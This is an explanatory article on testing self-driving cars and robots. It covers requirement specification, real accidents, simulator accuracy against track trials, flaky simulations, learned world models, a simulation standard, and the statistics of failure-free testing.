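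Dokhanchi and colleagues suggest an automatic check for vacuous runs. For a requirement of the form "if A, then B", a program also tests whether A stayed false throughout the run, and warns the tester if it did. This would flag both the traffic-jam score and the fast car. The check can't distinguish a good reason for A being false, such as a route without stop signs, from a bad one.

A parked car satisfies the stop-sign rule as well as the braking requirement. Chang and colleagues include a rule that the car must reach its destination, and a tester can also apply the vacuity check. These remedies deal well with mistakes in the logic, but they work only on conditions that someone has written down.

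Engineers also need to read a formula to notice what is missing from it. In *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019), Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues from Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology report that temporal logic is not well established in industry, because engineers from many disciplines have to understand the requirements. They let test engineers draw a requirement in Simulink, which is then translated automatically into a formula. A direct translation of a simple engine-speed limit over ten seconds came to more than 31,000 characters, so they added templates that keep the formula short.

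### Tempe, 2018

In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of her earlier movements, which made her path harder to predict. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

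The car was travelling at about 44 mph, so it covered roughly 110 m in those 5.6 seconds. With the slowest reaction and weakest brakes in the braking example, it would have needed about 54 m to stop. The Board named the test driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety practices.

People on both sides can use this accident as evidence. The requirement "never touch a pedestrian" covers the crash, and a simulated test with a person crossing mid-block might have revealed the fault. But engineers derive many smaller requirements from that goal, such as where the software should expect pedestrians. If the designers and the testers both assume that people cross at crosswalks, the design will pass the tests despite the fault.

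### San Francisco, 2023

In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and then stopped. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. They reported in January 2024 that the system had wrongly identified the crash as a side impact and started a programmed manoeuvre to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

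Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, and this manoeuvre would have met a requirement to leave the traffic lane after a crash. A requirement never to touch a pedestrian would have been little better, because the car would already have violated it at the first impact, and a simulation that ended there would not have shown the dragging.

A score based on kinetic energy would also have understated the harm. A 75 kg person moving at 7.7 mph has about 440 joules of kinetic energy, the same as after a 60 cm fall. Being dragged under a car at that speed causes injuries that the energy figure doesn't capture.

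The missing requirement, now easy to write, is that after a collision the car must not move while a person may be underneath it. Supporters of formal requirements can point out that this rule, once written, applies to every future test. Critics can reply that nobody wrote it until a woman was injured. The rule also works only if the car can detect a person underneath it, and failure to do so was part of the problem in San Francisco.

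### Behavioural competencies

NHTSA is trying to write testable requirements for driving behaviour. It plans to identify "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars, with tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements.

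The plan is at an early stage. In July 2026, the agency planned to ask the public and industry for comments, then finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. In October, the competencies were still only a possible topic in its paper for the UN forum. NHTSA continues to handle individual problems through enforcement and recalls, including Waymo's recall over construction zones.

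Morrison has also asked companies to stop their cars from getting in the way of emergency services. To be testable, this competency needs a definition of an emergency scene, a distance, a time limit for moving away and a rule for when the only way out is over a kerb. A fixed test could settle these details for one street layout and give manufacturers the certainty that Morrison wants, but a car could pass it and still block a fire engine on a different street.

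### Robots that follow spoken or written instructions

Many newer robots have no fixed task. A person tells the robot to "put the cup in the sink", and a neural network turns the instruction and the camera images into movements. The requirement changes with every instruction, so the tester needs a way to judge success for each one.

In simulation, engineers usually write a check by hand, for example that the centre of the cup ends up inside the basin. The check is exact and takes little computation, but it doesn't detect a plate that the robot broke on the way. A real kitchen has no simulator to supply the cup's position, so people watch the robot and judge the result. In *RoboArena* (2025), Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues had evaluators at several institutions compare two control programs on the same task without knowing which was which. People notice the broken plate, but they are slow and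 sometimes disagree.

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, can replace the human judge. Its errors distort the results in a predictable way. Suppose it recognises a fraction h of real successes and wrongly accepts a fraction f of failures. A robot with a true success rate s then appears to succeed at the rate

m = hs + f(1 − s)

If a judge marks 90% of successful runs as successes (h = 0.9) and 10% of failed runs as successes (f = 0.1), a robot that succeeds 10% of the time appears to succeed 18% of the time, and half of its apparent successes are false. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time appears to succeed only 86% of the time. Testers can correct the measured success rate m to get the true rate, s = (m − f)/(h − f), if they first measure h and f on runs that people have judged. The correction fails if the judge makes more mistakes on a new robot or task than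 it did on those runs.

Testers can also reword the instruction. "Put the cup in the sink" and "the cup belongs in the sink" should lead to the same result. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024), Karnik, Hong and colleagues used a vision-language model to write varied instructions for the same tasks, and found that leading robot models failed or behaved unsafely when given these instructions.

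However, a robot that still succeeds after its instruction is reworded may be ignoring the instruction. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that rewording had little effect on several robot models, and further tests suggested that the models largely ignored the instructions. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that models with success rates above 90% on a standard simulated benchmark acted the same even when the instruction was replaced with nonsense.

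These robots passed the original tests without using the instructions, because they had memorised what to do in each scene. Rewording the instructions can't detect this on its own, since a robot that ignores language will pass every rewording. The tester also has to change the meaning, for example by asking for the plate instead of the cup in the same scene, and check that the robot's behaviour changes.

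### A test with real failures

Researchers could settle much of this dispute by fixing a set of rules, collecting failures that happen afterwards, and counting how many the rules flag. The rules have to be fixed first because it is easy to write a rule that flags a known accident. Chang and colleagues have some of the material for this test because they built 27 near-accident scenarios from collision reports filed in California. But they used the scenarios to test simple driving programs and did not check which real failures their rules would have flagged.

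The count would also have to include ordinary journeys. About 63% of the recorded highway vehicles broke at least one of the German rules. If a rule set flagged 95% of real failures and 63% of ordinary journeys, a flag would be only 1.5 times as likely after a failure as after an ordinary journey. Counting only violations of the highest-ranked rules would probably reduce false alarms, but it might also miss more failures.

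Collisions would be too easy a test, since the rule "never touch anything" flags nearly all of them. A better test would use failures without a crash, such as blocking an ambulance or passing a stopped school bus, along with harm that continues after the first impact. The critics' argument would be much weaker if rules written beforehand flagged most of these cases. If each case needed a new rule, manufacturers would have good reason to expect that their current requirements are missing other rules too.

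## Do failures in simulation also happen in the real world?

Even when the requirement is right, a simulated run is good evidence only if the real robot would behave in much the same way. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real behavior the simulation-to-reality gap. It can cause false alarms, which are simulated failures that don't happen in reality, and missed failures, which are real failures that don't appear in the simulation.

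Suppose the car in the braking example has a delay of 0.7 s and the road allows a deceleration of 5.5 m/s². The car needs about 31 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian 30 m ahead. In a simulator set to 6 m/s², it stops with 0.75 m to spare, and the tester misses the failure. If the simulator is set to 5.5 m/s² and the road allows 6 m/s², the simulator produces a false alarm. With a delay of 0.3 s, the car stops with at least 5 m to spare at either value, so the error doesn't change the result. An inaccurate simulator is therefore most likely to give a wrong result near the border between success and failure, which is where a search for the most likely failure usually ends.

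### Where the errors come from

Some errors come from simulated physics. *A ROS 2-based Navigation and Simulation Stack for the Robotino* (2024) compares a small wheeled robot in simulation and in a real building. With one robot, the real trials took about 1% longer than the simulated ones. With three robots sharing the space, they took about 16% longer, largely because the robots ran their recovery routines more often. A simulator can thus look accurate for one robot but be much less accurate when several interact. The simulated robots also made some sharper turns, which the researchers attributed to wheel slip. BERT 2, whose simulated weights and materials had default values, also dropped parts far more often in simulation than in reality.

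Sensors are another source of error. Real images contain glare, noise and sudden changes of light, and a simulated laser scanner may return fewer points than a real one. A real computer also takes time to process each image, and a real motor takes time to respond, but a simulator may leave out these delays or run the software on a faster machine. Simulated people do only what their program allows, so if no pedestrian ever hesitates halfway across the road, the tests can't show that a car handles hesitation badly.

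### A real car on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated simulated tests with a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running Baidu Apollo 3.5. They tested the car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and built a detailed copy of part of the site in the LGSVL simulator. In the test scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, pauses partway and then walks on. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

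The researchers described the scenario in Scenic and used VerifAI to vary when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before pausing and how long they paused. The distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian always had to be more than 2.5 m. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre, so a violation with the pedestrian in front of the car is a collision or very close to one.

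Of 1,294 simulated tests, about 2% broke the requirement. The researchers chose seven tests and ran them 23 times on the track:

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, and surrounded by safe tests | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Five of the eight runs based on simulated failures (62.5%) were unsafe in reality, and 93.3% of the runs based on simulated passes were safe. If the simulated results had been unrelated to the real ones, a split at least this favourable would have occurred less than 1% of the time, assuming independent runs. But eight runs is a small sample, and five unsafe runs out of eight is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 24% and 91%.

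The failures revealed real weaknesses in Apollo, the car's software. In one run the car braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy paused, and finally hit it. Fremont and colleagues replayed the car's data and found that Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, Apollo switched back and forth between giving way and going first. In the fifth, it predicted that the dummy would walk around the car.

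The details matched less well than the verdicts. In one test, the smallest distance was 5.85 m in simulation but 1.94 m in one of the track runs. In another, it ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m over five track runs. Some of this variation arose because the track's platform couldn't start automatically at the right moment, and someone had to start it by hand when a countdown ended. Other possible causes are errors in the car's GPS position, differences in the laser data and the different computers that ran Apollo.

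To separate these causes, the researchers measured how the dummy had actually moved in four track runs and simulated each run five times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the largest difference between two runs in position or timing. Two otherwise identical runs have a distance of 1 if they are 1 m apart at one moment or if one starts a second late. The average distance was 5 to 11 between the real runs and their simulations, and 1 to 4 among simulations of the same run.

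A low enough Skorokhod distance would let engineers extend a guarantee from simulation to the road. For example, if reality never differed from simulation by more than 1 m, a simulated margin of 2 m would be enough. The simulated margin was about 3 m even in the two safest tests, so differences of 5 m or more rule out any such guarantee. Fremont and colleagues draw the same conclusion, although they consider the simulator good enough for choosing track tests.

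The 93.3% figure may also understate how many failures the simulator misses. About 26 of the 1,294 tests failed in simulation. If 62.5% of those are unsafe in reality, the simulator correctly identified about 16 unsafe tests. If 2% of the other 1,268 are also unsafe, it missed about 25, and five safe track runs are too few to rule that out.

### Small cars and distorted images

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) made many more comparisons by using a one-sixteenth-scale car. It drove around an 11 m track at walking pace, steered by a neural network that used only camera images. The researchers copied the track and the camera's settings in a simulator. They trained three types of network, each once on simulated laps and once on real laps, and confirmed that all six trained networks could drive 50 laps without leaving the track.

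Then they distorted the images while the car was driving, with effects such as fog, blur and noise. They also tried adversarial attacks, which add a slight pattern to every image, calculated to make the network steer the wrong way. They scored each lap for severity based on whether the car left the track, whether it returned and how soon the failure happened.

| Test | Same severity | Worse in simulation | Worse in reality |
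|---|---|---|---|
| 285 tests with distorted images | 165 (58%) | 44 (15%) | 76 (27%) |
| 36 tests with adversarial attacks | 20 (56%) | 16 (44%) | 0 |

The attacks worked better in simulation, probably because simulated images are cleaner and more predictable. Stocco and colleagues suggest testing such attacks in simulation alone, since none had a worse effect on the real car. That would be a cautious policy for this car, but it would produce many false alarms.

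With distorted images, the total number of failures was similar in simulation (197) and in reality (206). The failures differed mainly in severity, with the car leaving the track for good in 152 simulated tests and 191 real ones.

The 58% figure is hard to interpret. A failure in simulation and a failure in the real world count as a mismatch if they happen in different sections of the track, so agreement on whether the car failed at all could be higher. The simulated and real cars also used separately trained networks, so some mismatches may come from the training instead of the simulator.

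Agreement on one part of the system can also be misleading. In normal driving, the steering commands did not differ significantly between simulation and reality, but the car's position on the track did. Small errors and delays add up as the car moves, so comparing single images would have made the simulator look better than it was.

Engineers can use a simulation to choose which of the tests passed there to repeat on the real robot. Stocco and colleagues looked at 86 tests that the car had passed in simulation, 25 of which it failed in reality. They measured the network's uncertainty in each simulated test by how much its steering commands varied when it processed the same image several times with random parts of the network switched off. Running only the more uncertain half of the tests on the real car would have found 21 of the 25 failures.

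In a later study from the same line of research, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Valdez and Stocco (2025) compared simulation, real driving and two mixtures of them, again with a small car. In their mixed-reality tests, a real car drives on a real floor while software adds virtual obstacles to its sensor data. This made the data more realistic than in pure simulation, with no risk of hitting anything.

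### Bugs that a crude simulator can show

Some failures don't depend on realistic images or tyres. In *Can Robot Navigation Bugs Be Found in Simulation?*, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2017) examined what triggered bugs in an outdoor robot's navigation software and concluded that most could appear even in a low-fidelity simulation. Hodge and colleagues also cite evidence that simple simulators can expose navigation bugs.

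Failures caused by mistakes in a program's logic should also happen in the real world. Baidu Apollo's planner did not change lanes when the lanes were slightly too far apart, and its comparison of two distances gives the same result on any computer, however crude the graphics. A failure to recognise a pedestrian in low sun is much more likely to depend on how the simulator draws the scene. The share of simulated failures that also happen in the real world therefore depends on the kind of failure, which a single percentage for a whole simulator hides.

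### When two simulators give different answers

Two simulators that are both good guides to reality should give similar results. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, checked this with two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They tested PeVi, a system that warns a driver about pedestrians. They used a very simple scene with a straight road and one pedestrian, and removed buildings and shadows to make the two versions as similar as possible.

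A genetic algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed. It produced 400 tests in each simulator, all of which ended in a collision or near miss, since PeVi warns the driver but doesn't brake. A test counted as a failure if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. The researchers then ran each set of tests in the other simulator:

| Tests generated in | Repeated in | Failures that recurred | Passes that recurred |
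|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Pro-SiVIC | 78 of 229 (34%) | 133 of 171 (78%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | PreScan | 212 of 236 (90%) | 164 of 164 (100%) |

Of the 151 PreScan failures that didn't recur, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close. In the other 45, PeVi detected the pedestrian. So differences in simulated motion accounted for more of these cases than differences in detection, even though the starting positions and speeds were the same.

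Engineers would also have drawn different lessons from the two sets of results. In PreScan, most failures happened when the car travelled faster than 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and speed explained most of them. The results clearly matched on only one condition, which was that every test at 72 km/h or more failed.

Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators and guiding the search with measures that depend little on simulated sensors. The distance between the pedestrian and PeVi's warning area was the most consistent measure, and the time to collision was the least consistent. Following this advice makes results more repeatable, but it doesn't make the simulated sensors more realistic. The study didn't include a real car. The 90% figure doesn't show that the failures found in Pro-SiVIC would happen in the real world, because both simulators could be wrong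 in the same way.

Some researchers use several simulators to find failures that don't depend on a single simulator. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combines results from two general-purpose simulators and prioritizes failures that occur in both. The combined results predicted failures in a third simulator, which closely models a small physical car, better than the results from either simulator alone. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a search that runs each test in several simulators and looks for tests with low scores in all of them and little difference between the scores.

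Counting only failures that appear in both of two simulators reduces false alarms but misses more real failures. Suppose each simulator shows 80% of real failures and gives a false alarm in 20% of safe tests, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to show a failure cuts false alarms to 4% of safe tests but finds only 64% of real failures. Counting a failure in either simulator would find 96% of real failures, with false alarms in 36% of safe tests. Requiring both suits a team deciding which bugs to fix first, and accepting either is better for choosing what to try on a track.

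### Tests that give different results each time

The same test can even give different results in the same simulator, and software testers call such tests flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that between 1% and 5% of its simulated driving tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. The researchers discarded these tests. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of driving scenarios were flaky in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator. They traced this to unintended randomness from sources such as bugs and the software that draws the images. *SensoDat* (2024) mentions similar differences between repeated simulations of drones.

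*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2024) studied five test set-ups in two open-source simulators. It found that flaky tests were common and could significantly change the results of a randomised search.

A search can make the problem worse because it selects the lowest scores. Suppose 100 tests all have a true margin of 1 m, and random variation in the simulator adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m to each result. The lowest of the 100 results will average about −0.25 m. The search then reports a collision, although every test typically ends in a safe stop. Rerunning the apparent failure a few times would usually expose the mistake.

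Throwing out tests with inconsistent results is still risky. LGSVL gives repeatable results, so when Fremont and colleagues got different paths from five identical simulations, the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. The real car's behavior may vary in the same way. If a car hits a pedestrian in three out of ten identical simulations, engineers should record a 30% failure rate for that test and look for the cause. A single run would miss the problem 70% of the time, and five runs about 17%.

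### Sharing tests between cheap and costly simulators

Realistic simulators take longer to run, so testers have to choose between many crude tests and a few realistic ones. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) combines a fast, crude simulator with a slower, more realistic one. It first runs a sample of tests in both and trains a classifier to predict from a test's settings whether the two simulators will give the same verdict. During the search, a test runs in the fast simulator if the classifier's estimated probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the slower one otherwise.

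The researchers tried this on Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, two driving systems that also run on real research vehicles. For Autoware Mini, the simpler simulator gave the software the exact positions of obstacles and used simple equations for the car's motion. The more complex one, CARLA, simulated the laser sensor and more detailed physics. The simpler simulators were 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the more complex ones.

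In 592 paired tests, the simulators produced the same pass/fail result 78.5% of the time for Autoware Mini and 62.3% of the time for FrenetiX. Nearly all of these matches were passes, and both simulators showed a failure in just 1.7% of the tests. The paper's percentages imply that at most about a quarter of the failures in either simulator also occurred in the other. Two simulators can therefore have a high overall agreement rate but rarely agree on failures, which are what the tester is looking for.

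The next table shows the average number of failures found in searches of equal length, counting only failures that the compute-intensive simulator confirmed. The surrogate method uses that simulator only when the surrogate's prediction is too uncertain.

| Scenario | Cheap only | Costly only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses (Autoware Mini) | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
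| Vehicle cuts in (Autoware Mini) | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change on a highway (FrenetiX) | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the resource-intensive simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator during the search. The failures were also more varied. When the researchers grouped all the failures by similarity, SimFusion covered 88% to 100% of the groups, compared with 60% to 83% for the resource-intensive simulator alone. Even including the 7.4 hours spent collecting training data for Autoware Mini, SimFusion needed 37% less time per failure than the surrogate method.

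Most of these gains seem to come from mixing the two simulators, although Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier. SimFusion found only 17% more failures for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX than a control that chose the simulator at random for each test. Applied to the FrenetiX average in the table, the 22% implies that random switching would find about 36 failures, compared with 16 for the more computationally demanding simulator alone and 44 for SimFusion.

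The method also misses failures. The researchers took a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the slow one, where 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% failed for FrenetiX. A pass in the fast simulator is therefore weak evidence of safety. The experiment used no real car, so SimFusion's results show only how well it finds failures in the slow simulator. If CARLA draws pedestrians badly and this causes false alarms, the method will find those faster too.

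### Simulators learned from video

Engineers build an ordinary simulator from equations and 3D models. A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what comes next, so nobody has to specify the shape of a cup or how a towel folds. To run a test, the tester gives the model a starting image. The robot's software chooses an action based on that image, the model generates the next image as if the robot had carried out the action, and the cycle repeats.

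In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model for self-driving cars, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera images and laser data. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout or the other traffic, and they can also describe a change in words, such as different weather. This lets them test situations that Waymo's cars have hardly ever recorded, including a tornado or an elephant on the road. However, a simulated tornado can look convincing even if the model gets the effect of wind on the car wrong, and few recordings exist to check it against.

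Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) checks this more directly for robot arms. The researchers adapted Veo, a video generator, to respond to a two-armed robot's movements. They edited starting images to add new objects or backgrounds, ran eight versions of the robot's control software in the generated video, and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials on five tasks. They report that the video model predicted which versions would perform better and which kinds of change would harm performance most. They also used it to look for unsafe behaviour.

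Simulation can rank versions of the software correctly even if the success rates are wrong, as with crash rates from simulated traffic. The ranking therefore helps engineers choose between versions but doesn't show whether any of them is safe.

Learned simulators can also show events that are physically impossible. An object may vanish when the robot's hand covers it, or a pen may jump into a gripper that never touched it. Contact between small objects is especially hard to simulate, because a few millimetres decide whether a grasp succeeds and the difference barely shows in the image. These errors can make a robot appear to succeed in simulation when it would fail in the real world. An ordinary simulator can also get contact wrong, but it records where each object is, and a monitor can check that record. In a generated video, a person or another neural network has to judge what happened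 from the images.

### ISO/PAS 34506 and its three levels

Regulators need a way to decide which simulators to trust. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that the International Organization for Standardization released ISO/PAS 34506 in November 2026. The standard sets out how to qualify a virtual test environment, meaning the simulator and everything used to run tests in it. Experts from the University of Warwick and Transport Canada led the work.

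The scheme has three levels, covering the simulator's performance, the process of developing it and the way people use it. For the braking example, the evidence might look like this:

| Level | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Performance | Simulated stopping distances are within 0.5 m of those measured on a track |
| Development | Engineers record the source of each tyre value and repeat the comparison after every update |
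| Usage | Testers use the simulator only for the speeds and road surfaces in the comparison |

Each level helps prevent a different mistake. An accurate simulator can become inaccurate after an update, and a simulator that works well on dry roads may be useless on ice. The 0.5 m error in the table would be acceptable in a test where the car stops with 5 m to spare, but too large in one where it stops with 0.3 m to spare.

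The standard can support the evidence manufacturers submit under UN Regulation No. 185, but it doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a self-driving technology company that contributed to the standard, told Highways News that he looks forward to the standard covering the latest advances in simulation. Learned simulators would be hard to qualify at the development level because they have no list of tyre values to inspect. The closest equivalent is the training footage, which may contain very little of the situation under test.

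### Matched trials

The best way to find out how well simulated failures predict real ones would be to publish many more trials like those at GoMentum Station, in which researchers run the same tests in a simulator and with a real robot. They should record the simulator's predictions first, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the real results. They should also repeat a random sample of the simulated passes with the real robot, since repeating only the failures can't reveal real failures that the simulator misses. Each test needs several runs in both settings to distinguish differences between the simulator and the real world from ordinary variation between runs.

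Measuring the share of false alarms this way is practical. If about 60% of simulated failures are real, roughly 90 independent runs would measure that share to within 10 percentage points. At GoMentum Station, eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs. At that rate, 90 runs would take them around four days.

Missed failures take many more runs to measure. If 1% of simulated passes fail in reality, measuring that rate to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 runs, or some 60 days. Researchers could reduce the number of runs by running more of the tests with small margins or high uncertainty, as Stocco and colleagues did, along with a smaller random sample of the rest.

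Track trials can't show whether simulated people behave like real ones, because a dummy on a motorised platform doesn't react to the car. Researchers would need to compare simulated pedestrians and drivers with recordings of real ones around driverless cars. The companies that operate these cars already have such recordings and could publish the comparison without releasing the footage.

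## What does it show when testing finds no failure?

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) argues that most search methods give no guarantee when the testing budget runs out, which keeps them out of certification. On this view, even if the requirement is right and the simulator is accurate, a long search that finds no counterexample means little unless the tester can also measure how much of the space of disturbances the search examined. Many engineers would still become more confident in the robot after such a search, especially if the same tool had found faults in similar robots.

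### The rule of three

The calculation is simplest when a tester draws every run independently from the disturbance model p(x). If the system fails with probability P, the chance that n runs in a row all succeed is (1 − P)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n ln(1 − P) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small P, ln(1 − P) is close to −P, so

P ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, if n random runs produce no failures, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure probability. If the true probability were higher, n runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. The commercial truck planner had no collisions in 2,000 random runs, so we can be 95% confident that it collides in at most about 1 in 670 simulated cut-ins.

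A system with a serious fault can easily pass every test. With the normal distributions used earlier for delay and deceleration, the car in the braking example hits the pedestrian in about 1 in 1,200 encounters. A tester who ran 1,000 random encounters would see no collision about 43% of the time. The rule would then give an upper bound of 0.3%, which is correct but might still be too high a collision rate to accept.

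### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to test driving. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, its makers would need

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. The difficulty is that deaths are so rare per mile. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, as RAND, the research organisation where Kalra and Paddock worked, points out.

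Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it isn't the demonstration they described, because Waymo's main safety figures combine deaths with serious injuries and so don't show whether those miles were free of deaths. The company's comparison with human drivers also covers only surface streets, while the figure of 1.09 covers all American roads.

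Waymo also changed its software many times over those miles, and strictly speaking each update restarts the count. Between the end of January 2025 and the end of June 2026, its cars averaged about 12.6 million driverless miles a month. At that pace, driving 275 million miles on one version would take 22 months. A version used for eleven weeks would collect about 32 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles would only show that the death rate is below about 9 per 100 million miles, a limit more than eight times the human rate.

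Developers can reasonably argue that a small update doesn't erase everything they learned from earlier versions, but they can't always tell which updates are small. A change to one component can expose a fault in another, as happened when Waymo's cars began driving past school buses in 2025.

### Why a failed search doesn't satisfy the rule

An adversarial search chooses each run based on the results of earlier ones, so its runs are neither independent nor typical of real use, and dividing three by the number of runs doesn't give a valid upper bound on the failure rate. A few hundred runs may be better evidence than a million random ones if the search moves quickly towards failures wherever they exist, but even 10,000 may reveal little about the rest of the space if it keeps returning to one corner. Importance sampling can correct for deliberately chosen disturbances only if the tester knows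 how likely the sampler was to draw each one.

Random runs that find no failure can put a limit on how common failures are among the inputs they draw, but they can't show that none exist. In the falsification competition, random sampling made ten attempts of 1,500 simulations each to push the gearbox model past its speed limit, and never succeeded. By the rule of three, fewer than about 1 in 5,000 of the inputs it draws break the limit. Yet other tools found failures, in some cases within a few simulations. A real driver who holds the accelerator to the floor would also break the limit much more often than the random generator did.

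A tester can get some confidence from a failed search by measuring how often the search tool succeeds when there is something to find. ForeSee broke the gearbox's speed limit in eight of ten attempts. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a similar system does or doesn't contain such a failure. If ForeSee would find it 80% of the time, a failed search lowers the chance that the failure exists from 50% to

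0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

Ψ-TaLiRo never found a violation of the speed limit in the same contest, so a failed search with it would leave the chance that a failure exists close to 50%. Running the same tool again is less informative than the first run, since it may miss the same failure for the same reason. By this calculation, engineers are right to grow more confident after a failed search, but only if they know the tool's success rate on similar problems, which few developers publish for a complete robot.

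### Measuring coverage

Testers use several coverage measures to describe what they have exercised:

| Measure | What testers count | What they can miss even at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Lines or branches of the software that ran | A line that works at one speed and fails at another |
| Requirements | Requirements whose conditions arose in a test | A requirement that arose only in easy cases |
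| Situations | Kinds of situation that occurred, such as a cyclist at a junction in rain | Kinds that nobody put on the list |
| Parameter combinations | Combinations of values, such as every pair | Failures that need three particular values at once |

Code coverage is useful for finding software that no test has run, such as the missing error handling that crashed the BERT 2 robot's control code. It reveals very little about a neural network, which usually runs the same lines of code for every image, so one photograph of an empty road could give 100% coverage.

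Situation coverage is based on the robot's surroundings instead. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae of the University of York proposed it in 2015 as a criterion for testing autonomous robots. *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (2015), which is about testing robots that collaborate with people, cites their proposal.

In *Coverage-Driven Verification*, Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015) used a method from microchip design to test a robot that hands objects to people. In coverage-driven verification, engineers first list what the tests should reach. A program generates tests and runs them in simulation, monitors check whether the robot meets the requirements, and another program records which items on the list the tests have reached. The engineers then direct new tests at the gaps until none remain, which is called coverage closure. Araiza-Illan and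 colleagues built such a system for the handover task, automated as much of it as they could, and concluded that the approach was feasible. In the BERT 2 study, coverage records showed that the simulations had never tested the limit on the robot's hand speed near people.

Random tests miss much of such a task because the person has to do several things in order. Suppose a handover requires four actions, and a generator picks each one at random from five possibilities. Only 1 test in 625 would reach the moment when the robot lets go. Engineers can instead use a model checker to try to prove that the robot never lets go. The model checker returns a counterexample, which is the sequence of actions the test needs.

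A list of required skills can also show where a complete driving system is weak before anyone estimates its crash rate. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware for 14 behavioural competencies in simulation and on a track, and it demonstrated 6. Their tests also found previously unknown dangerous scenarios, which is a good reason to keep testing after working through a list.

### Ten billion cases

Testing every combination of parameter values quickly becomes impractical as parameters are added. A test with ten parameters and ten values for each has ten billion cases. At one second per simulation, running them all would take about 317 years. A thousand computers could finish in about four months, but two more such parameters would raise that to 32 years.

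Testers can cover every pair of values with far fewer runs. For ten parameters with ten values each, 121 carefully chosen tests are enough. These would include the braking example's combination of the longest delay and the weakest brakes. But any three parameters have 1,000 combinations of values, and 121 tests can include at most about 12% of them. If the car hits a pedestrian only when a slow reaction, weak brakes and heavy rain coincide, the tests will probably miss the collision.

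Running every case on the grid still leaves the values between grid points untested. Suppose the pedestrian stands 34 m away, where about one in 800 pairs of delay and deceleration leads to a collision. A tester divides the rectangle of possible pairs into 100 equal cells and simulates the midpoint of each. All 100 tests pass, and even the worst ends with half a metre to spare. The tests miss the collisions because these all lie in the corner of one cell, away from its midpoint.

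### Searches that come with a guarantee

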